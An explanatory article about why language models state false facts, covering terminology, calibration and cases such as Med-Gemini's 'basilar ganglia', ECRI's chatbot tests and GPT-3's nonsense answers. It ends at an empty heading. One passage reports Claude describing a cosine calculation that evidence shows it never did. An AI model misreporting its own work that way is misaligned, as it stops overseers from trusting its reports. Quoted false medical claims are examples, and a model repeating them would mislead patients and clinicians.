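# Hallucination as confident fabrication: how language models invent false facts about the body and other familiar subjects

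## What does it mean for a language model to make up a fact?

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and a *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Med-Gemini, a medical model from Google, once reported an old stroke in a patient's "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The brain has basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside it, and a basilar artery.

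Models also hallucinate about court cases, scientific references and people's birthdays. Errors about the body stand out because the subject is ordinary, and they have encouraged the belief that models make their strangest errors about things everyone knows. Whether that is true depends partly on what "making up" a fact means, and more on what "familiar" means.

### How a model produces a sentence

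A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program running the model picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities come from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over huge amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the word that came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text supplies only examples of fluent writing, with no labels that mark statements as true or false. Developers then use sample conversations and ratings of the model's replies to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Post-training can also teach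 *abstention*, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the company's efforts to teach abstention as relatively successful but imperfect.

A language model can write a well-formed sentence without having learned the fact it states. Take a sentence that begins "The muscle at the base of the thumb receives its nerve supply from the". Nearly every text that starts this way goes on to name a nerve, and a model can learn that pattern from thousands of sentences about other muscles. The training text may state the correct nerve for this muscle many times or not at all. Either way, the model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, adding up to 100%, and some nerve ranks highest. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, but standard tests do little to make it more likely, because they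 reward a lucky guess and give nothing for abstaining. OpenAI draws the same contrast with spelling and brackets, which large models seldom get wrong because the patterns recur everywhere, whereas an arbitrary fact follows no pattern.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models grew more capable, the usual meaning widened to include fluent text that is factually wrong.

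Researchers still use the older senses of the word. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. Liu and colleagues note that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. They propose stating the "reference world" against which the reply is judged. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. (Under their scheme, a claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown, whereas the broader definition also includes unsupported claims.) Anatomy is easier than most subjects in this respect because the reference world is the human body, which has the same bones in everyone apart from some individual variation.

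Researchers also disagree about whether an error counts as a hallucination when the model expresses doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only confident errors should count, because a reply that admits uncertainty warns the reader to check it. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Published hallucination rates therefore often mix false assertions with hedged guesses and abstentions, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

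Some clinicians object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means a perception without an outside stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" instead, which means filling a gap in knowledge with a plausible invention, without intent to deceive. Patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, do this and typically believe their own accounts. Smith and colleagues conceded that fewer people know the word and that it is less evocative. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, also prefers "confabulation", because "hallucination" implies an error of perception.

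*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, June 2026) makes a longer comparison with psychiatry. Human and machine confabulation both fill gaps, and the wording of a question can influence both. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. Similarly, a model is more likely to produce a confident falsehood when a user asks it to explain why vaccines cause autism. The article reserves "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which have a sound signal to misread and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

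De Boer and colleagues are explicit that the likeness is limited to observable behaviour. A patient has a conscious mind in which the processes that check a memory's source and order have broken down. A language model has no memory of a lived past, and its "gap" is a limit of its training data or of what its internal numbers encode. Their article is an argument from resemblance, with no new experiment, so it is better support for the choice of word than for any account of the cause.

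The term "confabulation" is also difficult to use in practice because researchers mean different things by it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, restricts it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

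Kim and colleagues nearly reverse this. They reword a question and ask it again under different instructions and settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion"; if it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. By that test, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gives the right answer. The labels also conflict for an old trick question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use this to illustrate confabulation, while Kim and colleagues treat it as the classic semantic illusion.

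The re-asking test is useful whatever its results are called. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods, corrective methods worked far better on errors that rewording could fix than on errors it could not. The labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases, but they remain provisional because an eleventh might still produce the right answer. The share of errors that persist through every paraphrase tried is therefore an upper limit on the share that the model cannot answer correctly under any wording.

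The harshest alternative to "hallucination" is *bullshit*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced with indifference to its truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Some philosophers hold that this describes language models exactly. They argue that concern for truth plays no part in predicting likely words, so the same process produces both correct and false answers. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that normally sees the world and occasionally sees it wrongly. A model can produce bullshit in this sense without intending anything, because the absence of concern for truth is enough.

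This fits pretraining well but fits the finished assistant less well, because developers train assistants to abstain. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism inside their model Claude that makes it decline to answer unless another mechanism marks the subject as known. They apply Frankfurt's word more narrowly, to a case in which Claude was given a cosine too hard for it to compute, produced an answer, and described a calculation. The researchers found no evidence that the calculation had taken place. "Bullshit" also has a drawback as a name for errors in general, because it covers true answers as well as false ones and so can't be used to count errors.

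Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred another word, "fabrication". "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but most of the literature still uses it as the general term. "Confabulation" is clearest in its clinical sense of filling a gap.

### Two kinds of confidence, and calibration

Kim and colleagues call a response confident when it contains no explicit expression of doubt. This describes its *stated certainty*, which is how sure the wording sounds. *Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. If "basal" has a probability of 0.6 at some point in a sentence, and "ganglia" has a probability of 0.9 after "basal", the two-word answer has a probability of 0.54.

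An ordinary reader sees only a model's wording, which may not reflect the probability the model gave its answer. A model can give a nerve's name a probability of 0.3 and still write "It is the ulnar nerve." OpenAI reports that when its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of those researchers, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The variation suggests that no single title had most of the probability. However, a low probability does not always indicate doubt about the fact, because the probability can be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "femur" and "thigh bone."

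*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, and it applies to either kind of confidence. Suppose a model answers ten anatomy questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If eight are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. In practice, ten answers are too few to judge by, since luck alone could turn eight right answers into six. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* compares calibration to weather forecasting: when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of such days. *Expected calibration error* summarizes calibration in a single number. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of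 answers in its band.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give mostly wrong answers. This happens if it puts 10% confidence on every answer and is wrong nine times in ten. Abstaining when appropriate can even be easier for a weak model. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

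### Three meanings of "familiar"

"Familiar concepts", in the idea that false answers cluster around them, can mean the subject of the question, a name in the question, or the model's answer.

A *familiar subject* is one that most people, and most training text, deal with often, such as the hand or the eye. A *recognised name* is a name or term that the model has encountered often enough to treat as known, whether or not it has the fact that the user wants. Anthropic's work on Claude shows why recognition needs its own term. Claude answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown person. When Claude recognised a name but had no other information about the person, recognition could switch off its default refusal, and Claude then invented an answer. A *popular answer* is one that appears often in text, whether or not it is right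 for the question.

These can diverge widely. Suppose a user asks for the longest bone in the body of a barreleye, a deep-sea fish, and the model replies "the femur". Barreleyes have no legs and no femur. Few people ever write about barreleyes, but "the femur" is a very common answer because it is correct for humans. The reply alone does not show whether the model treats the name "barreleye" as known.

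Researchers who sort errors by subject would count this reply as evidence that models fail on unfamiliar subjects, while those who sort by answer would count it as evidence that models fall back on familiar answers. Neither group would be mistaken. In the "basilar ganglia" example the pattern is reversed, because the brain is a familiar subject and hardly anybody writes that phrase.

### Four kinds of error

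Some false answers are *inventions*, in which the model makes up a thing or a detail that doesn't exist, such as a muscle that nobody has. "Confabulation", in its clinical sense, describes this kind of false answer best.

A *conflation* merges two real things, such as the basal ganglia and the basilar artery. Their names don't have to sound alike. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and adds a reasonably accurate description of his novels. The prize and the novelist are both real, but the winner was Jon Fosse. Conflations are hard to catch because each part is correct when looked up separately.

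*Acceptance of a false premise* occurs when a user asks a *false-premise question*, which assumes something untrue or meaningless, and the model answers as though the assumption were sound. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country that exists only in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model answers "Freedstadt", even though a document supplied with the question explains that Freedonia has no real capital.

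In *repetition of a human falsehood*, the model makes a false statement because people often wrote it, for instance that human beings use only a tenth of their brains. This error, usually called an *imitative falsehood*, can occur without a gap in the training text or a trick in the question. De Boer and colleagues exclude it from confabulation because they consider the model misinformed. The exclusion makes sense, since more text might fill a gap, but more text of the same sort would strengthen an imitative falsehood.

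One reply can belong to more than one kind. The Freedonia answer rests on a false premise and includes a city invented to fit it. The false premise in the prompt about vaccines and autism is also a common human falsehood. The kind can be hard to determine, because an apparent invention may be copied from an obscure web page, and outsiders can rarely search the training text to check.

Invented details are a fairer test than common falsehoods of whether models do worse on familiar subjects. A falsehood that people often repeat is popular by definition, so a collection of such errors cannot by itself show that familiarity with the subject makes models less accurate. If nobody ever wrote the false detail, its popularity cannot explain the error, and any link with familiarity must come from the subject or the name.

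## Which false facts about the body have been documented?

The "basilar ganglia" is one of the best publicly documented anatomical errors by a language model. Google published the Med-Gemini output containing the term, a neurologist spotted the mistake, and Google gave several explanations for it. Even so, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model made up the term or copied it from human writing.

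### The "basilar ganglia"

Med-Gemini is a family of models that Google made by training its general-purpose Gemini models further on medical data. One of them, Med-Gemini-3D, writes radiology reports from CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices through the body. Gemini could already process a video as a series of frames, so Yang, Xu and colleagues gave it the slices of a scan as frames, with depth in the body replacing time (*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, 2024). They trained it on 657,719 scans from three hospital regions in the United States, along with the radiologists' reports.

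Their paper, a preprint released before peer review and dated 6 May 2024, shows two head scans, each with the model's report and the radiologist's. For the first scan, both reports described mild shrinkage of the brain's outer layer and changes in its white matter. The model added an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died because its blood supply failed, so the phrase describes an old stroke.

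The radiologist had reported no old infarct, but Google's researchers labelled the example "correct" and presented the infarct as one the radiologist had missed. Outside readers have only Google's judgement as evidence that it was there.

The name draws on two real structures. The basal ganglia help control movement, learning and emotion, while the basilar artery carries blood to the brainstem. Doctors typically treat a stroke or abnormality in one very differently from a problem in the other, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025).

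Google's blog post announcing the models, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), used the same example. Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, noticed the error after seeing the paper's authors promote their work. He pointed it out to Google on LinkedIn and contacted the authors directly. It is unclear when he found the error. Tangermann, in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part*, wrote that it took more than a year to catch, but The Verge, which interviewed Moore, reported that he looked at the paper "early on". The gap of a year or more is between the preprint and the press coverage, which began in August 2025.

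Google first changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without acknowledging the edit, and employees told Moore that the word was a typo. After Moore publicly criticised the silent edit, Google restored the original word and added a caption describing "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. According to the caption, the meaning of the report was unchanged. In a LinkedIn comment, the company called the error a misspelling. A spokesperson later told The Verge that the system had found a real abnormality and "used an incorrect term to describe it".

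The preprint still contained the error when The Verge published its article. In June 2026, *Incident 1164* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, listed no correction. This is weak evidence that the error remained, because the entry relies only on The Verge's article and the database's editors may not have checked the preprint again.

The preprint has more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. Google did not directly answer when The Verge asked why none of them had caught the mistake.

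### Typing error, learned misspelling or conflation?

Google restored "basilar" as the model's original output, so by its own account the error didn't come from whoever prepared the figure. "Typo" can then only mean that the model misspelled the right word. That describes the size of the error but doesn't explain where the extra letters came from.

The caption offers an explanation. Radiologists often dictate their reports to speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes their words incorrectly. If "basilar ganglia" appeared often enough in the resulting text, Med-Gemini would have learned to write it. The model would then be repeating a human falsehood, as with the invented disease bixonimania, although here people would have passed on a wrong word rather than a wrong belief.

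The preprint contains some indirect support for this. The model's report and the radiologist's report on the same scan both include the sentence "no bleed, mass effect, midline shift or abnormal intracranial fluid is seen". A second long phrase also appears word for word in both. The model had evidently learned the stock phrases of these hospitals, and it could have learned a recurring misspelling in the same way. It also seems to have used the phrases without fitting them together, because a sentence ruling out "infarction" comes straight after the old infarct. (A radiologist might use that sentence to rule out only a new stroke.)

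People do confuse "basal" and "basilar". *Treatment of acute basilar artery occlusion by retrograde puncture*, a published case report, describes a patient with a blocked basilar artery but gives the diagnosis as "acute basal artery occlusion". That mistake replaces "basilar" with "basal", the reverse of the error in "basilar ganglia", and one example does not show that "basilar ganglia" was common in Google's training reports. Corrado and Barral call the mis-transcription common but give no count or example.

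The third explanation is that the model conflated two structures. The AI Incident Database describes the error this way, and Tangermann considers it likely. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge he was "much more likely to believe" that the error was a hallucination than a typo. They base this on the resemblance between the names. The suspicion is reasonable because a model can join "basilar" to "ganglia" without having seen them together.

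The word "basilar" may have come from chest reports rather than from the name of the artery. Radiologists also use it for the base of the lungs, and one of the human-written chest reports in the preprint includes the phrase "left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the bottom of the left lung. Yang and colleagues built Med-Gemini-3D on a model they had trained on a very large collection of chest X-ray reports. "Left basilar" was probably common in those reports, which could have raised the probability of "basilar" after "old left". Nobody has published a test of this idea.

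Google could settle much of the question by counting how often "basilar ganglia" occurs in the training reports. If it never occurs, the caption is wrong, though the phrase could still have come from the general text on which Google trained Gemini earlier. If it does occur, Google could compare how often the reports and the model use it. Suppose radiologists wrote "basilar" in one of every 200 mentions of the basal ganglia. A model that used the wrong word about as often would simply be reproducing its training text, but one that used it in every tenth mention would need a further explanation.

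Researchers with access to the model could also run it on the same scan many times, or check the probabilities it gave "basal" and "basilar". If "basal" was much more probable, the published report was an unlikely random pick. They could also ask the language part of the model what the "basilar ganglia" do and which arteries supply them. A correct description of the basal ganglia would suggest that "basilar" was only a variant spelling, while a description that mixed in facts about the brainstem would suggest a deeper confusion.

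Outsiders cannot run any of these tests because the training reports are private and Google has not released the model, citing safety concerns about unmonitored medical use. Google has also not published a count of how often the phrase appears in those reports, though it could do so without revealing anything about any patient.

The second and third explanations can also both be true. A doctor who wrote "basilar ganglia" may have mixed up the two structures, in which case the model repeated a human mistake. If the phrase was common in the training reports, the case is not evidence that models invent facts about familiar subjects.

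Google's claim that the meaning was unchanged is plausible for a human reader, since an artery has no ganglia and the phrase can hardly refer to anything but the basal ganglia. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at Providence, a health system with 51 hospitals, disagreed that the error was minor: "Two letters, but it's a big deal." He worries about mistakes that spread from one record to the next. Providence found a note in which someone had accidentally recorded a positive cancer test as negative, and an AI tool that read the patient's notes kept repeating the error.

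### Real diseases that the patient does not have

Nobody has basilar ganglia, so a claim that a patient has them is always false. A model can also report a real disease or structure in a patient who doesn't have it. Whether that claim is true depends on the patient, so a reader needs the scan to catch the mistake.

Yang and colleagues tested Med-Gemini-3D on 92 head and neck scans. A radiologist compared each of the model's reports with the original one and judged that 53% would have led to the right care. Only 17% were at least as good as the original. The researchers then examined the radiologist's notes on cases where the original report would have led to the right care and the model's would not. About half of these cases involved missed findings and the other half involved hallucinated ones, such as cysts and subdural hematomas (collections of blood between the brain and its outer covering).

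The test included 27 scans without any findings. The model's reports would have led to the right care for only 45% of these, compared with 57% of the 65 abnormal scans. Because a normal scan has no findings to miss, the roughly 15 unacceptable reports on normal scans must have contained something false, unless the original radiologist had overlooked an abnormality. The model presumably invented these false findings without being prompted by a trick in the question.

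A single radiologist assigned all of these grades, and radiologists can differ widely. In a related test on chest X-rays, the researchers started with seven readers but discarded two readers' scores because they agreed too little with those of the panel's two chest specialists.

In one of the chest reports, the model added a plausible detail that the image didn't support. It correctly described overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm, both signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but it also reported an "increased ap diameter", meaning a chest that is unusually deep from front to back. Doctors usually see this on an X-ray taken from the side, and the model had only a frontal view. A reviewing radiologist therefore called the detail a hallucination, although it may well have been true of the patient.

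Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, tried MedGemma, a newer Google model, on an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When she gave the patient's age and sex and asked what the model saw, it identified the problem. When she asked only what it saw, it replied, "The X-ray shows a normal adult chest." When she showed it an X-ray with gas under the diaphragm, it answered correctly the first time but listed several wrong diagnoses after a slight change of wording.

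The Verge reported these as individual examples, so they give no error rate. They show that the model could reach the right answer from the same image, which makes both errors semantic illusions in Kim and colleagues' terms. Both errors are also misreadings of a picture, like miscounted fingers, and provide little evidence of what the model has learned about anatomy in general.

### Answers to examination questions

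False statements are easier to identify in exam answers than in open conversation because exams have an agreed standard. In a 2023 test, graders accepted as valid 42 of ChatGPT's 63 answers to ear, nose and throat exam questions. The false answers included a diagnosis that the specialty does not recognise and an invented way of locating the frontal sinus, an air-filled space in the forehead bone.

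Both of these look like inventions. The second is more revealing because the frontal sinus is real, so a reader who looked up the name would find nothing wrong with it. Only someone who knew how surgeons find the sinus would notice that the method was false. The overall score is out of date because developers have replaced the 2023 versions of ChatGPT several times.

### ECRI's "invented body parts"

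In January 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of health technology hazards (Wicklund, 2026, *Dangerous AI Chatbots Top ECRI's 2026 List of Tech Hazards*). In its announcement, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI said chatbots had suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and "even invented body parts" in response to medical questions.

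ECRI's announcement does not name the chatbots or the body parts, so readers cannot tell whether the parts were pure inventions or conflations of real names. It also does not make clear whether ECRI found the errors in its own tests or took them from other people's reports. ECRI could have been referring to the "basilar ganglia", so its statement does not establish a second, independent case of a model naming a nonexistent body part.

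ECRI asked a chatbot whether it would be acceptable to place the return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. The chatbot wrongly said yes. The current leaves the patient's body through this electrode, usually a large pad on the skin. Skin over bone can make poor contact with the pad, so the current concentrates in a smaller area and may burn the patient.

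The shoulder blade and the electrode are both real, but the chatbot wrongly said that the shoulder blade was a suitable place for the electrode. ECRI's question could also be answered with a no, unlike a question about a foot with two eyes, which assumes that the eyes exist. The error may simply be a wrong answer that sounded right. It is hard to assign to any of the four kinds because ECRI has not published the chatbot's reasoning or traced the advice to a human source.

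In *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*, ECRI says it chooses hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of medical devices, and that its testing found chatbots recommending products or methods that could harm patients or staff. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, reports in *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI deliberately tested only widely available chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. ECRI left out products designed for health questions, including ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that draws on medical journals.

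The public accounts omit the number of questions, their exact wording, the chatbot versions and the share of wrong answers. ECRI reserves its full report for members. Its ranking does not measure error rates either, because ECRI orders hazards by how urgently it thinks they need attention, not by how often they cause harm. The electrode test shows that a general-purpose chatbot gave dangerous advice at least once. It would take a published set of questions and answers to find out how often current chatbots do so, and whether they make more errors about the shoulder blade than about an obscure ligament.

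## Why do models answer questions that make no sense?

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, how many eyes his foot had. GPT-3 answered, "Your foot has two eyes." Lacker had early access to the model and wanted to see how close it came to passing for a human in conversation, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. He published the exchange in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) and advised anyone judging such a test to include some nonsense questions.

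The correct answer to his question is none. But people rarely ask how many of something there are unless there is at least one, so the wording implies that the foot has eyes, and GPT-3 answered as if it did. Models have improved unevenly since then. In one large test from early 2026, the best model clearly rejected nine in ten nonsense questions, while others still answered nearly all of them.

### How two eyes became the likeliest answer

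GPT-3 was a pretrained model without the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so it continued whatever text it received. To get answers from it, Lacker used OpenAI's recommended opening text, which contained five questions about life expectancy, American presidents and baseball, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence. He typed his own question underneath, and GPT-3 wrote the next line. Earlier exchanges stayed in the text, so GPT-3 could answer sensibly when he asked just "Why?"

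GPT-3 did well at first, answering that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs. Lacker guessed that web pages state such facts, so he looked for comparisons so mundane that nobody would have written them down. GPT-3 got four out of five of these right, but it said that a pencil was heavier than a toaster. He then tried things that nobody would ever talk about. When he asked how many eyes various things have, GPT-3 answered two for a giraffe, two for his foot, eight for a spider, one for the sun and one for a blade of grass.

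By the time Lacker asked about his foot, the text contained only questions and direct answers, with no example of rejecting a question or admitting ignorance. Another direct answer was therefore the most likely next line. The previous answer, "A giraffe has two eyes", supplied a pattern. Once GPT-3 had written "Your foot has", a number was the obvious continuation, and "two" was both the number in the previous answer and the usual number of eyes. Lacker did not publish the probabilities, so this account is a reconstruction, but it fits the other answers. The correct "eight" for the spider shows that GPT-3 was not just copying the last number it had written.

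GPT-3 also answered nonsensical questions about history. Asked who was president of the United States in 1700, it named William Penn, and for 1600 it named Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker called these good guesses, because each person had governed something connected with the later United States. The form of the question made a ruler's name a likely answer, and the date narrowed the choice. GPT-3 could also have objected that the country did not exist yet, but nothing in the text made that response likely.

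Lacker's questions about feet, eyes and grass are poor evidence that models go wrong about familiar subjects, because he chose the subjects himself, for a combination that nobody writes about. GPT-3 answered questions with unfamiliar words in the same way, explaining how to "sporgle a morgle" (by using a sporgle) and counting three "bonks" in a quoit. The foot answer became famous because any reader can see that it is absurd.

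### Giving the model a way to object

Lacker warned that a different opening text could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically, and noted that his contained no examples of nonsense. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, soon tried one with two examples of nonsense questions. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested this idea more thoroughly and reported the probabilities. With Cammarata's text in place, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of about 36% as the first word of its reply to the question about bonks. The second most likely first word was "A", at 17.5%, which led to the invented answer "A quoit has two bonks."

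The main test used a longer opening text with more examples of both sensible and nonsense questions. GPT-3 always picked the most likely token, so its answers weren't random. It rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including "How many eyes does a foot have?", and still answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight. The one nonsense question it failed to reject was about the volume of a square, which people also ask seriously.

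It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions and wrongly rejected the other seven. It could not have answered five of those seven, such as one asking for the Gmail password of Larry Page, a founder of Google. The other two asked for the address of San Francisco City Hall and why so many people still think communism is a good idea.

That score is somewhat generous. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both sample questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. It answered correctly after two sensible "how" questions were added to the samples, and the score includes this as a success. The score also leaves out eight sensible questions worded like the nonsense samples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, so it was relying partly on particular words. For example, one nonsense sample asked where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn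 to play piano?" It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

The follow-up shows that GPT-3 had information that could separate sense from nonsense, contrary to the simplest reading of Lacker's test. A handful of examples cannot teach a model what feet and chickens are, so GPT-3 must have learned whatever it used to tell the two questions apart during pretraining. Lacker's opening text did not prompt it to use that information.

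It is harder to say how much GPT-3 had learned. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a forum post that defended the model along the same lines, argued that nonsense is much easier to spot after a warning that it may appear. The commenter guessed that one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense, and that the warning raises the expected share to one in three. On those figures, to become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that favours nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 without the warning, but only 8 to 1 with it. A crude clue, such as two words that rarely appear together, could be enough for 8 to 1, whereas 40,000 to 1 probably takes some grasp of the subject. The false alarms about pianos and rainbows suggest that GPT-3 was using crude clues.

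GPT-3 also had trouble distinguishing nonsense questions from real questions it couldn't answer. In one commenter's trial, it responded "yo be real" when asked for the great-grandparents of Warren Harding, an American president. Another commenter ran nearly the same prompt and got several sets of names, which were apparently wrong. GPT-3 also rarely identified physical impossibilities. In the main test, it answered that a bulldozer could fit inside a breadbox and that a person could walk to Mars.

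### Walking downstairs backwards

In January 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. He reported the results in Mind Matters (2022), an AI news and commentary site. Two of the answers were yes, one of them because "the spiral stairs curve outwards", although Smith had not mentioned a spiral staircase. Another answer was no, and the other was that it depended, followed by a question about whether he had a TV.

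Smith's question is odd, but it makes sense and has an obvious answer, so a false premise cannot explain the errors. The contradictions suggest that the wrong answers were arbitrary. The *Nature* paper on semantic entropy calls such answers confabulations.

On 18 March Smith asked GPT-3 the question twice more, and both answers advised against it in the same words. He suspected that contractors at OpenAI were correcting embarrassing answers by hand. OpenAI denied employing anyone to edit answers, and Smith later accepted that he had been mistaken. Luck alone is a possible but unlikely explanation, because if only one in four answers still advised against it, two in a row would happen once in 16 attempts. A more probable cause is that the model had changed. OpenAI had recently trained GPT-3 further on replies that about 40 contractors had written or ranked, which affects answers in general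 without anyone rewriting a particular one.

### The record for crossing the English Channel on foot

Bordoloi, a journalist writing for the website Sify, asked ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel entirely on foot. Nobody holds such a record, but ChatGPT named Christof Wandratsch of Germany, with a time of 14 hours and 51 minutes on 14 August 2020. *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* (Bordoloi, 2025) dates the question to 2023 and says that the answer went viral and that several papers quoted it.

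The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender had already put a version of the question to GPT-3, which gave a record of 18 hours and 33 minutes and no name. Hofstadter published the exchange in his 2022 Economist essay, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. Bordoloi's first article cites the essay for another of the essay's examples. The essay is the earliest known source of the question, but the answer naming Wandratsch comes from Sify. The two answers came from different models, so writers who quote the example should say which version they mean.

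Wandratsch is a real long-distance swimmer who has swum the Channel very fast. ChatGPT seems to have taken a name that often appears near the words "record" and "English Channel" and attached it to a feat he never performed. It therefore conflated separate things as well as accepting a false premise.

The premise is also less absurd than it looks. Another commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* pointed out that an asylum seeker once walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours and was prosecuted for it. A reader of Bordoloi's article later posted a new ChatGPT reply stating that no such record existed and that the crossing was technically impossible. That is better than inventing a record, but it doesn't account for the tunnel.

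The other examples in the essay are harder to dispute. GPT-3 gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was "transported for the second time across Egypt". When Hofstadter and Bender swapped the bridge and the country in the question, it gave a date in October 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and took them as evidence that there were no concepts behind GPT-3's prose.

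His conclusion is open to the same objection as Lacker's test, because he does not say what text came before each question. If he and Bender asked their questions in a single session, the first silly answer would have made more of them likely, since GPT-3 was continuing a text in which nonsense got straight replies. The essay shows that GPT-3 would state absurdities with no sign of doubt, but not that it couldn't recognise them.

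### Meanings for sayings that nobody says

The lack of an option to object is a good explanation for why a bare pretrained model answers nonsense questions, but a weaker one for a finished product, whose developers choose the instructions and can train it to decline. In April 2025 people found that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above ordinary search results, would explain sayings that did not exist. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reported that users only had to type a made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning".

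The best-known made-up idiom was "You can't lick a badger twice", which Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* credits to a Bluesky post by Greg Jenner. According to the AI Overview, it means that you can't deceive someone again after tricking them once. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" as a test and got the explanation that a harmless or well-meaning person cannot stop a large, destructive event. Zwicky (2025), in *Hallucinated proverbs*, quotes another example from Wired, "a loose dog won't surf", supposedly a playful way of saying that something is unlikely to happen.

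These interpretations are reasonable, and a person who had to guess what the badger saying meant might well give the same one. But the overviews falsely presented the phrase as an established saying. The Wired article adds that they also explained how such phrases arose, and those histories were invented.

The word "meaning" makes a definition likely here, much as the run of questions and answers made another answer likely in Lacker's test. People normally type it after an expression they have read or heard, so a definition usually follows text of this form. Like the foot example, the badger and dog examples combine common words in a way nobody uses. How often AI Overviews failed in this way is unknown, because the examples come from people who shared the funny ones.

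### One invented detail in a patient's case

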